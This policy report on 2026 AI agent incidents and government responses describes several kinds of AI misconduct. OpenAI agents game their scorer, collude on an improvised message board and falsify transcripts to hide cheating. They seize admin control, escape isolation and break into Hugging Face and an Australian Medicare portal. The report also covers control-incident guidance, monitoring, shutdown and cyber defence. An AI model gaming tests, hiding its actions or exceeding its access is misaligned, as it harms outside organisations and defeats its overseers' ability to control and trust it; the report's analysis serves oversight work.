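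The best evidence on the scale of the attack comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even after recognising, in their written reasoning, that the attack was outside their assigned task.

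The agents were probably trying to pass their tests. Many had to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited in the way the test required, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions online.

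The investigators' version fits the evidence better. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. They didn't think this was enough, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. So a developer that only kept test answers off the internet would leave much of the motive in place. It would also need to remove impossible tasks, which OpenAI's report does list among the causes.

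### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents inside its network. The activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login details that matched some that had already been replaced after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and made its first public disclosure the next day (OpenAI, 2026). By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

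OpenAI acted fast once it knew about the attack, but it found out partly by luck, seven days after the attack ended. Nobody at the company had stopped it; Wijk and colleagues report that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and they don't know why so many ended then.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training left messages for one another and got onto the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an internal system crashed, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the system offline and made repairs. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

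Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Its report says the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize at the time that the agents were communicating, or understand why it mattered. The company had much of the evidence it needed, but the people with the authority to stop the tests didn't have it or didn't understand it.

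### What invited investigators could establish

OpenAI voluntarily brought in the METR and Redwood researchers and gave them considerable help. The researchers spent six days at the company over three visits, after planning for only two days, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

The terms limited what the researchers could find. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The May warnings, OpenAI's response and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the researchers wrote that any omission important to their conclusions was marked. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of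 the transcripts they evaluated, OpenAI's agents had made small falsifications to try to hide their cheating.

The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this affected some of their judgements during drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

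METR has since argued for independent "root cause" investigations to establish which training runs produced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, so METR suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts. OpenAI received roughly this narrower kind of investigation. Even the basic facts reached the public in stages. OpenAI first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), about two weeks after it admitted responsibility.

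### The Medicare breach

The Australian case was smaller, but OpenAI handled it worse. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it saw no personal health records or other sensitive data. The model was unreleased, though accounts differ on whether it was in training or under evaluation at the time.

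OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing old incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a publicly listed address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives these dates. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too.

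| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of its role | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of the intrusion | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Late September, from the Australian government |

The 84-day delay resulted from two failures. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice what its agent had done, depending on when in August it found the breach, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would shorten only the second delay. Shortening the first, which was longer, would require better monitoring.

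### The hearing in Sydney

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend. Kwon said the company had waited to share information because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that it was better to share partial information. Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

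Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", yet he agreed that Australia might never have discovered it if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. The search goes back to November 2025, so the number could well rise.

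Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off when a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. This had allowed the company to report another hack to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. The speed is encouraging, but the new precautions had not kept agents out of government systems. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website.

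Australia set up a task force to investigate, began a review of government computer systems and was considering whether the hack had broken the law. A prosecution might be difficult, since computer crimes usually require intent and nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to break in. Ministers were also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Kwon argued that a legal standard would set "clear expectations", whereas OpenAI had previously had to invent its own.

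The Australian government already had plans for more expertise. In November 2025 it had announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise ministers and regulators, and earlier in 2026 Albanese had announced an AI office to coordinate oversight and regulation. The institute could help officials interpret an incident or judge whether a developer's repairs were adequate, but it would not normally see an unreleased model at work inside an American company. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, heard about the breach from the developer.

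### Government testers run the same risk

A government that takes over dangerous tests from developers can cause the same kind of harm. In July, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs.

AISI published a report on the incident, as a public body should, but like OpenAI it was reporting on itself. An evaluator that is independent of developers can still make mistakes that harm the public, so rules on containing agents should also apply to government laboratories.

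### Why rules tied to release miss these cases

A test required before release would never have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. This is a bigger gap than testing a model too late. Under Executive Order 14409, American developers can offer a model to the government before trusted partners receive it, but a model meant only for research has no planned release to partners. China's filing rules exclude research and development. The EU's AI Act also has an exclusion for research, though EU lawyers may find a way to apply the Act to the summer's incidents.

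The order in which these rules apply also assumes that release makes a model more dangerous to outsiders, but release may reduce the danger of accidents of this kind. Before release, evaluators deliberately remove safeguards, and a model in training is still learning what to refuse. OpenAI repeated its cyber test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company measured this itself, on one kind of task, but a reduction is plausible.

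California comes closest to covering the stage before release, by requiring confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Those summaries describe what a developer expects to happen. California, New York and Illinois also set deadlines for reporting incidents, but their definitions of an incident would exclude most hacks in which nobody is hurt.

A government could instead impose duties as soon as a developer gives capable agents long tasks with little supervision, whatever it plans to do with the model. The objection is that developers run such agents in enormous numbers, and approving every run would halt research. The duties could reasonably apply to the system in which the agents run, rather than to each run, and cover what the agents can access, who monitors them and who can stop them. The American guidance of October 2026 takes this approach but is voluntary.

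### Ten voluntary practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026. CAISSI wrote it for NIST, with specialists from the other two agencies. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision.

The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, compromising the operator's policies, controls or security measures. It can happen in development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they don't count as the main cause of a control incident.

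National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises all ten practices, and The Vanguard USA reported on the same document. Each practice leaves important decisions to the developer:

| Practice | What the agencies recommend | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, limit contact between them and be able to stop them quickly | How much access a task needs, and when stricter isolation is possible |
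| 2. Readiness of staff | Set severity scores, run drills, use outside auditors and start runs only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk | The scores, the auditors and the level of risk that satisfies its leaders |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, its machines and the network, and set traps that reveal an escaped agent | Where each agent's boundary lies |
| 4. Protecting the monitors | Keep agents away from logs and monitoring tools, and attack the monitors to find their weaknesses | How hard to test them, and when they are good enough |
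| 5. Evidence | Keep the weights, logs and reasoning records, and have people verify the key facts | How much material an investigation needs |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and cancel stolen credentials | What triggers a shutdown, and which agents are similar |
| 7. Recovery | Rebuild from verified copies and check that new controls would have caught the incident | How much remaining risk to accept |
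| 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, and share timelines and transcripts | Whether to go beyond its legal duties, and what to share |
| 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then share further details and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA | Whether to share anything the law doesn't require |
| 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible | What is appropriate, and how early is feasible |

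The definition is probably the most useful part. OpenAI's agents had arguably caused control incidents under this definition in May and June, before any of them attacked Hugging Face, because they had got round the company's controls. If OpenAI had used such a definition, staff would have had to classify those events instead of dealing with each as a separate technical fault. However, the agencies list how to score an incident's severity as future work, so a developer could still give the same event a low score and carry on.

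The shutdown practice addresses the decision of 27 June more directly, because a rule that automatically stopped a run when agents left their boundary would have taken the choice away from the staff on call. But the developer still writes that rule, and a company under pressure to finish its tests has a reason to set a high threshold for stopping, since false alarms waste expensive computing time.

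Practice 7 might not have prevented the July attack. The agencies suggest replaying an incident to see whether the new controls would catch it. OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it found on 5 July and would quite possibly have passed such a check, but the agents then found a different weakness. The first practice partly addresses this problem, because it is for developers to expect agents to find flaws "frequently". Leaders who took that seriously would have wanted to do more than fix the last known flaw before restarting on 7 July. They would also have needed to know about the message board, and OpenAI's leaders did not grasp its significance.

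If an incident happens during training, a careless correction could teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. The agencies therefore also recommend recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. This is good advice, but researchers don't yet have a dependable way to tell whether a correction has removed the behaviour or only hidden it.

### Whether voluntary guidance will change anything

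The case for voluntary guidance is that the methods are new and the agencies expect them to change, so detailed rules written in October might have been obsolete by spring. Guidance can also gain some legal force without a statute. According to the *National Law Review* article, the practices will probably become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which could affect lawsuits, contracts and insurance.

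A court can use that benchmark only if the victim finds out what happened, and by Kwon's own account, Australia might not have. The notification practices therefore matter most for legal purposes. They are also where the developer has the most discretion, because almost everything the agencies ask for beyond existing law is voluntary.

An executive at the security company Mitiga makes a related criticism in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts about 30 incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and estimates the true number is above 80. About half reached an outside party, and none of those victims was training or testing an agent, so the guidance isn't addressed to them. He adds that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that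 Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

His company sells security services to potential victims, and he overstates the omission, since practice 8 covers how the developer treats them. But he is right that the document gives a hospital or small firm no advice on how to recognise and investigate an intruding agent. He recommends that organisations rely on logs that their own systems make and the agent cannot reach. The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case support this advice.

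NIST also plans to revise its general guide to handling cyber incidents. It may add a part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, before either attack, with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings in November. Participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond. This strengthens the case for automatic shutdown and for deciding in advance who must be told about an incident.

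### Britain plans its own response

The British government has begun planning how officials should respond when an agent causes serious harm. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that ministers were developing the plans with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department for digital policy. Ministers want a specialist capability that can quickly establish what has gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected.

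The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says existing emergency plans may not be enough, because a major incident involving agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. The Hugging Face attack supports the point about speed, since about 700 agents were taking part by the afternoon of the first day.

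Under the plan, officials could help a British hospital or council even if the developer did not, which the American guidance does not provide for. The plan could also give developers a single, staffed point of contact. This would correct a simple failure in the Medicare case, where a foreign company emailed a general address to tell the government that its agent had been in government files.

In October, though, the plan was little more than a statement of intent. Ministers had not said when an incident would count as serious or who would take charge. They also had not proposed that developers hand over the transcripts and logs officials would need to work out what an agent had done. They were considering a duty to report near misses under a cyber security bill, but until such a duty exists, developers can decide whether to contact the government and how much to tell it. Narayan's announcement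 did not include a power to order a developer to shut its agents down, although some campaigners and legislators want one.

His message to developers also focused on release. He told them to investigate unexpected behaviour and said, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". OpenAI could have fully followed that last instruction in July, because it had never meant to release the research model.

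## Software flaws: preparing public services for AI-assisted attacks

Rules on testing and disclosure mostly apply to developers. Hospitals, councils and government departments also have to protect themselves, because criminals are getting models that can find flaws in the software these organisations run. The organisations can use similar models to find the flaws first, but then they have to repair them.

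An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw in one system, but a defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, make sure it doesn't break anything else and install it on every affected machine. Each machine stays vulnerable until the fix is installed, and once a flaw is announced, attackers can try to exploit it before that happens. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. The average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers fell from about 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023, and is now often less than a day, according to Cisco's own data, cited in FedTech's *Cisco* (2026).

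### How long defenders have

When a new model is much better at hacking, defenders have some time before that capability becomes widely available. It usually appears first in a closed model and later in an open-weight one. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this gap at four to seven months, based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

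Defenders can search for flaws during only part of the gap, because they also need time to get access to the new model and to fix what they find. If the gap lasts *G* days, access takes *A* days and a fix takes *F* days, they have *G* − *A* − *F* days to search. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses in government from 50 days to eight, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The table applies both repair times to AISI's estimate. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days, so the table also shows the effect of a 40-day wait for access.

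| Gap before wide availability | Wait for access | Days to search if a fix takes 50 days | Days to search if a fix takes 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (122 days) | None | 72 | 114 |
| 4 months (122 days) | 40 days | 32 | 74 |
| 7 months (213 days) | None | 163 | 205 |
| 7 months (213 days) | 40 days | 123 | 165 |

The faster repairs add six weeks of searching time, about as much as the 40-day wait removes. A government that negotiates early access but repairs flaws slowly therefore loses most of the benefit.

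These figures are probably optimistic. Narayan gave no breakdown by severity, and a few machines could stay unrepaired for months even if the typical time is eight days. The monitoring service deals with known weaknesses, many of which presumably have a fix ready to install, whereas someone has to write a fix for a newly discovered flaw. Some criminals will also get round a closed model's safeguards before any open-weight model catches up.

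The gap could be longer or shorter next time. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances. When open-weight models catch up, attacks could become much cheaper. At advertised prices, one attempted attack on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

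Once a flaw is public, the months in the table no longer matter. If attackers start using it within a day, a department that takes eight days to install the fix is exposed for about a week.

### Searching the government's own code

In June 2026 the British government published the results of its first attempt to use frontier models this way. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the science and technology department, held weekly hackathons with help from AISI. Staff from nine government organisations searched code their organisations had already published online.

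Each team built its own tools. One team passed the code through six AI agents in turn, with each agent challenging the previous one's conclusions. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after confirming that a backup protection was in place. A person then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. Another team ran conventional scanning software first and gave the results to a model as leads. The model then read the code, worked out whether separate weaknesses could combine into one attack, and checked which attacks were feasible.

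The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings at a cost of £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, excluding staff time. In one of the worst, an outsider could post a comment on a proposed change to a public service's code, and the automated system that handled such changes would run any code in it. An attacker might have used this to steal passwords and approve their own changes. Departments already had other protections against some of the flaws, and they fixed all the critical ones.

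Public code was a sensible place to start because attackers can read it too, and departments could give it to an American AI company with little extra security review. A second pilot was to cover more departments and include private code. *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) reports that by December the two pilots had found and helped to fix 1,352 flaws in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, and attributes the figures to parliamentary documents. The government calls the programme Project Dromos.

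The total counts findings, so it is a poor measure of how much safer the departments are. It does not separate dangerous flaws from trivial ones or new discoveries from known problems. In October the Cabinet Office called the first thousand or so "potential" vulnerabilities. It is also unclear whether departments have fully repaired all 1,352. The spokesperson quoted in CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* said only that they had fixed every critical weakness. The spokesperson also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws, but this is reassuring only if the departments kept logs that would have shown such attacks.

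The total also doesn't measure how many flaws remain. The government could estimate this by having two teams search the same code separately. If each team found 100 flaws and 80 were the same, the estimated number of flaws in the code would be 100 × 100 ÷ 80, or 125. If only 20 were the same, it would be 500. The method assumes that the searches are independent. Teams using the same model would tend to find the same flaws, making the estimate too low. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools were flooding the Linux security list with duplicate reports.

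Many weaknesses are outside a department's own code, for example in bought software, old servers or badly configured cloud accounts. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for cloud misconfigurations on their own research platform. Other public bodies could copy the exercise if they have engineers to spare.

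### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The pilots cover central government. For essential services run by others, ministers are relying on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had its second reading in the Commons in January 2026 and was still not law in early December. The Bill updates 2018 regulations covering services such as health, energy and water. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience* (2026), it adds data centres, which would be regulated by Ofcom, and larger managed service providers (firms that run other organisations' IT), which would be regulated by the Information Commissioner's Office.

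Covered organisations would have to meet minimum security standards, keep a tested plan for responding to attacks and report serious ones within 24 hours. Those that don't comply would face higher fines. Including IT providers makes sense because one provider may have access to the systems of dozens of hospitals or councils. The 24-hour deadline is much shorter than the 15 days California gives AI developers, but it applies to the victims of attacks. A quick warning lets the authorities alert other organisations with the same weakness while the attack is still under way.

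The new rules would not cover government departments. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), 10 Downing Street promised an amendment committing ministers to review whether the rules should cover government services. This commitment is weak because ministers would still be fining hospitals for failings that carry no penalty in their own departments.

The government is also considering whether to add near-miss reporting and protection against loss of control. Officials plan to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to comply.

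Deciding what counts as a near miss will be the hard part. A hospital's firewall may block thousands of automated intrusions a day, and a regulator would learn little from a report on each. Requiring reports only when an AI agent got past at least one layer of protection would be more useful, but the hospital would have to notice the intrusion. Australian officials did not know that an OpenAI agent had opened files on their Medicare website until OpenAI emailed them. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting will have little effect unless organisations can also see what agents are doing at the time. Her company sells such monitoring, but the Medicare case supports her argument. Requiring developers to report would also help, because they hold the agents' records.

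### October: the PHP flaws

In August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. The flaw could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. OpenAI independently reported it on the same day. The volunteers who maintain PHP kept the reports confidential while they prepared a fix, with help from a team led by OpenAI.

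Details leaked on Tuesday 20 October, and the volunteers released the fix on Wednesday 21 October, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). The NCSC had told organisations to consider going offline if they could not fix their systems at once. Most of the shutdowns began that Wednesday, although The Straits Times dates them to 22 October. Oxford and Edinburgh councils took down their websites, as did the Office for Budget Responsibility, a week before the Budget. The Dutch government suspended DigiD, its national digital identity service.

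The chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects websites, said the company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before the public announcement. It saw tens of thousands in the 45 minutes afterwards and hundreds of thousands within two hours, as LBC's *Websites around the world taken offline after AI finds ‘critical’ security flaw* reported. Even a department that met Narayan's eight-day figure would have been far too slow.

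OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did and had opened a "defender's window". This is probably true, though the company has an interest in saying so. But the window mainly helped the people writing the fix, who took between 51 and 81 days, depending on when in August they received the reports. Most website owners had about a day to respond to the leak. This was unavoidable, because a warning to millions of owners in August would also have reached the attackers.

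Some website owners didn't know who was supposed to install the fix. PHP runs on the server, and the security company Wordfence warned that automatic updates to WordPress, a popular website builder, would not include the PHP fix. LBC's *Websites across whole internet may go dark* quotes Wordfence's advice to find out who was responsible for the server. Organisations could have found this out before October.

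A minister told the House of Lords that 32 government services were offline and four partly unavailable. Downing Street said that no large public-facing service was affected and that the smaller ones were "down for update, but not hacked", according to LBC's *'The most severe flaw in software history'*. On that evidence, the British government coped fairly well. Taking a site down is a reasonable precaution when the public can manage without it for a few days, but it would have been a much worse option for a hospital's patient records.

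### November: the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In late November, someone attacked the systems of the DWP, which runs Britain's state pensions and welfare benefits, and the department took online services down as a precaution. Pension and benefit payments continued, and extra staff answered the phones, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. The department said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost, but it was still investigating, and some of the affected systems held personal data. By the start of December, it had not said when online services would return.

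The role of AI is less clear. On 30 November, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated that AI tools had enabled the attack. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" the use of AI. Downing Street's written statement went back to the weaker claim that the speed and nature of the activity "suggested" AI had been used. Martin (2026) describes the difference in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*.

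The government had not explained how the attackers got in, which AI tools they used, or whether AI helped a human hacker or carried out the attack itself. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) adds that nobody had named the agency that made the assessment. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because criminals have used fast automated tools for decades. The weaker statement is safer to rely on until the investigation reports.

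The suspicion is still plausible. Since September, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in attacks in which hackers connected AI models to ordinary hacking tools and let the models plan, check the results and try again. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the agency's view that these attacks used known weaknesses and gave hackers no new abilities. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

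If attackers mostly use old weaknesses, British public bodies would gain more from spending on installing existing fixes and replacing old systems than on hunting for new flaws. But attackers may turn to new flaws once open-weight models can find them cheaply, which the PHP discovery suggests could happen. Defenders therefore need to do both, though a department that has not installed last year's fixes should start there.

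### The American clearinghouse

The US government has focused more on coordinating repairs made by others. Executive Order 14409 provides for early access for some operators of critical infrastructure, and for a clearinghouse to keep companies from duplicating one another's searches for flaws, verify reported flaws, decide which are urgent and distribute the fixes. The administration launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Companies participate voluntarily.

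In the United States, a team at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has also scanned government software, using Mythos, and found a significant number of flaws, according to unnamed sources cited in NDTV Profit's *US Government Turns To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity Audits*. The agency has not published a count, so outsiders cannot compare its results with Britain's.

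Gold Eagle's success will depend on sorting serious flaws from minor ones. Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said in October that the agency was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and would use AI to pick out the serious ones. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reported that he also said most flaws "can be safely ignored", for instance because outsiders cannot reach the systems they are in. His point is a useful corrective to the large totals that governments and AI companies announce. But ignoring minor flaws carries a risk, since a model can sometimes combine several of them into a serious attack.

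Security specialists quoted in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* want the clearinghouse to remove duplicates, demand a minimum standard of evidence and help pay for repairs. One pointed out that a central database of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The government can reduce this danger by keeping technical details only until a fix is out, but it still needs to know about unfixed flaws to coordinate repairs.

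### Does early access help?

Companies with early access have produced many findings, but there is much less evidence of repairs. The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing reportedly found 10,000 significant flaws in a month. In June the Atlantic Council reported that Anthropic's models had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and produced 23,019 findings. At the time, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them, or 6 per cent.

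That percentage will have risen since, because many of the reports were only weeks old. But the people who receive them are overloaded. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and a company that sends them hundreds of valid reports without offering help may leave them worse off. An open-weight model could rediscover any unrepaired flaw a few months later.

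Early access therefore seems to work when it comes with people to write and install the fixes. The British hackathons had departmental staff who could do both. The PHP volunteers had help from OpenAI's team and still needed about two months. A rural hospital with one IT technician, if given a powerful model, would mostly find flaws it lacks the staff to fix.

Small organisations are the most likely to be left out because they lack the contacts to get early access and the staff to use it. Foreign governments may be excluded too. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* noted that when the US government barred foreigners from Mythos and Fable in June, it was unclear whether the British hackathons could continue with those models. The organisers had found that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well if engineers give them narrow,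 well-structured tasks. Losing one company's model is therefore less serious for defenders, though attackers can also use a slightly weaker model.

Open-weight models could help the organisations that early access leaves out. A council could run one on its own machines to search private code without sending the code to an American company. AISI found that on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But criminals would get the model at the same time as the council, so the council would have no head start.

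### Whether the money matches the need

In January 2026 the British government announced £210 million for a Government Cyber Action Plan, in which it admitted that it would miss its target of protecting all government organisations against known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030 (techUK's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector cyber security*). An executive at the security company Illumio called the sum "nowhere near enough". He would benefit from more spending, but the government's admission supports his view.

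The October Budget added more funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will develop AI agents for defence. The government is also spending £24 million to extend the work of the pilots. These sums total £154 million, the amount that Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists for strengthening cyber defences, so they are probably the same money. Another £40 million will pay for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

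Burnham's office puts the total new money at £500 million, but this covers testing frontier models as well as protecting schools, hospitals and councils. City AM's *Labour pencils £210m cyber plan to curb escalating attacks* reports that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion. Preventing one attack on that scale would save almost four times the £500 million. That is a good argument for spending the money, but it doesn't show that the amount is enough, and the government has not published an estimate of what full protection would cost.

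The first hackathons found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in computing, so finding flaws is the cheap part of the work. The NERV Centre will add to the list of known problems, and most of the Cyber Shield money is for technology that developers have yet to build. But hospitals and councils also need staff to install fixes and budgets to replace systems that can no longer be fixed. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC itself blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Galbraith (2026), in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argues that the new programmes will depend on execution as well as technology.

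The National Cyber Action Plan, which is meant to protect businesses and the public as well as government, might correct the balance. It was first due by the end of 2025. Officials then postponed it from July and again from mid-November, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026). In early December the government still had not published it, and the new date was 9 December. By then it would be more than eleven months late, which is longer than AISI's upper estimate of seven months for open-weight models to catch up.

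## Biological and chemical misuse: screening, detection and the evidence of risk

Governments also fear that AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated company network, but they cannot ethically ask an amateur to make a dangerous virus to see whether a chatbot helps. Researchers use safe substitutes instead, and their results depend a good deal on which substitute they choose.

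### A trial with real laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of "uplift", the extra success a person has at a task with AI help. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

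The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that means very little. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

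Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a novice had a 10 per cent chance of completing such a task with the internet alone, the chance with AI would be about 14 per cent, with a plausible range of 7 to 26 per cent. The models may have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot, though some benefit is more likely than none.

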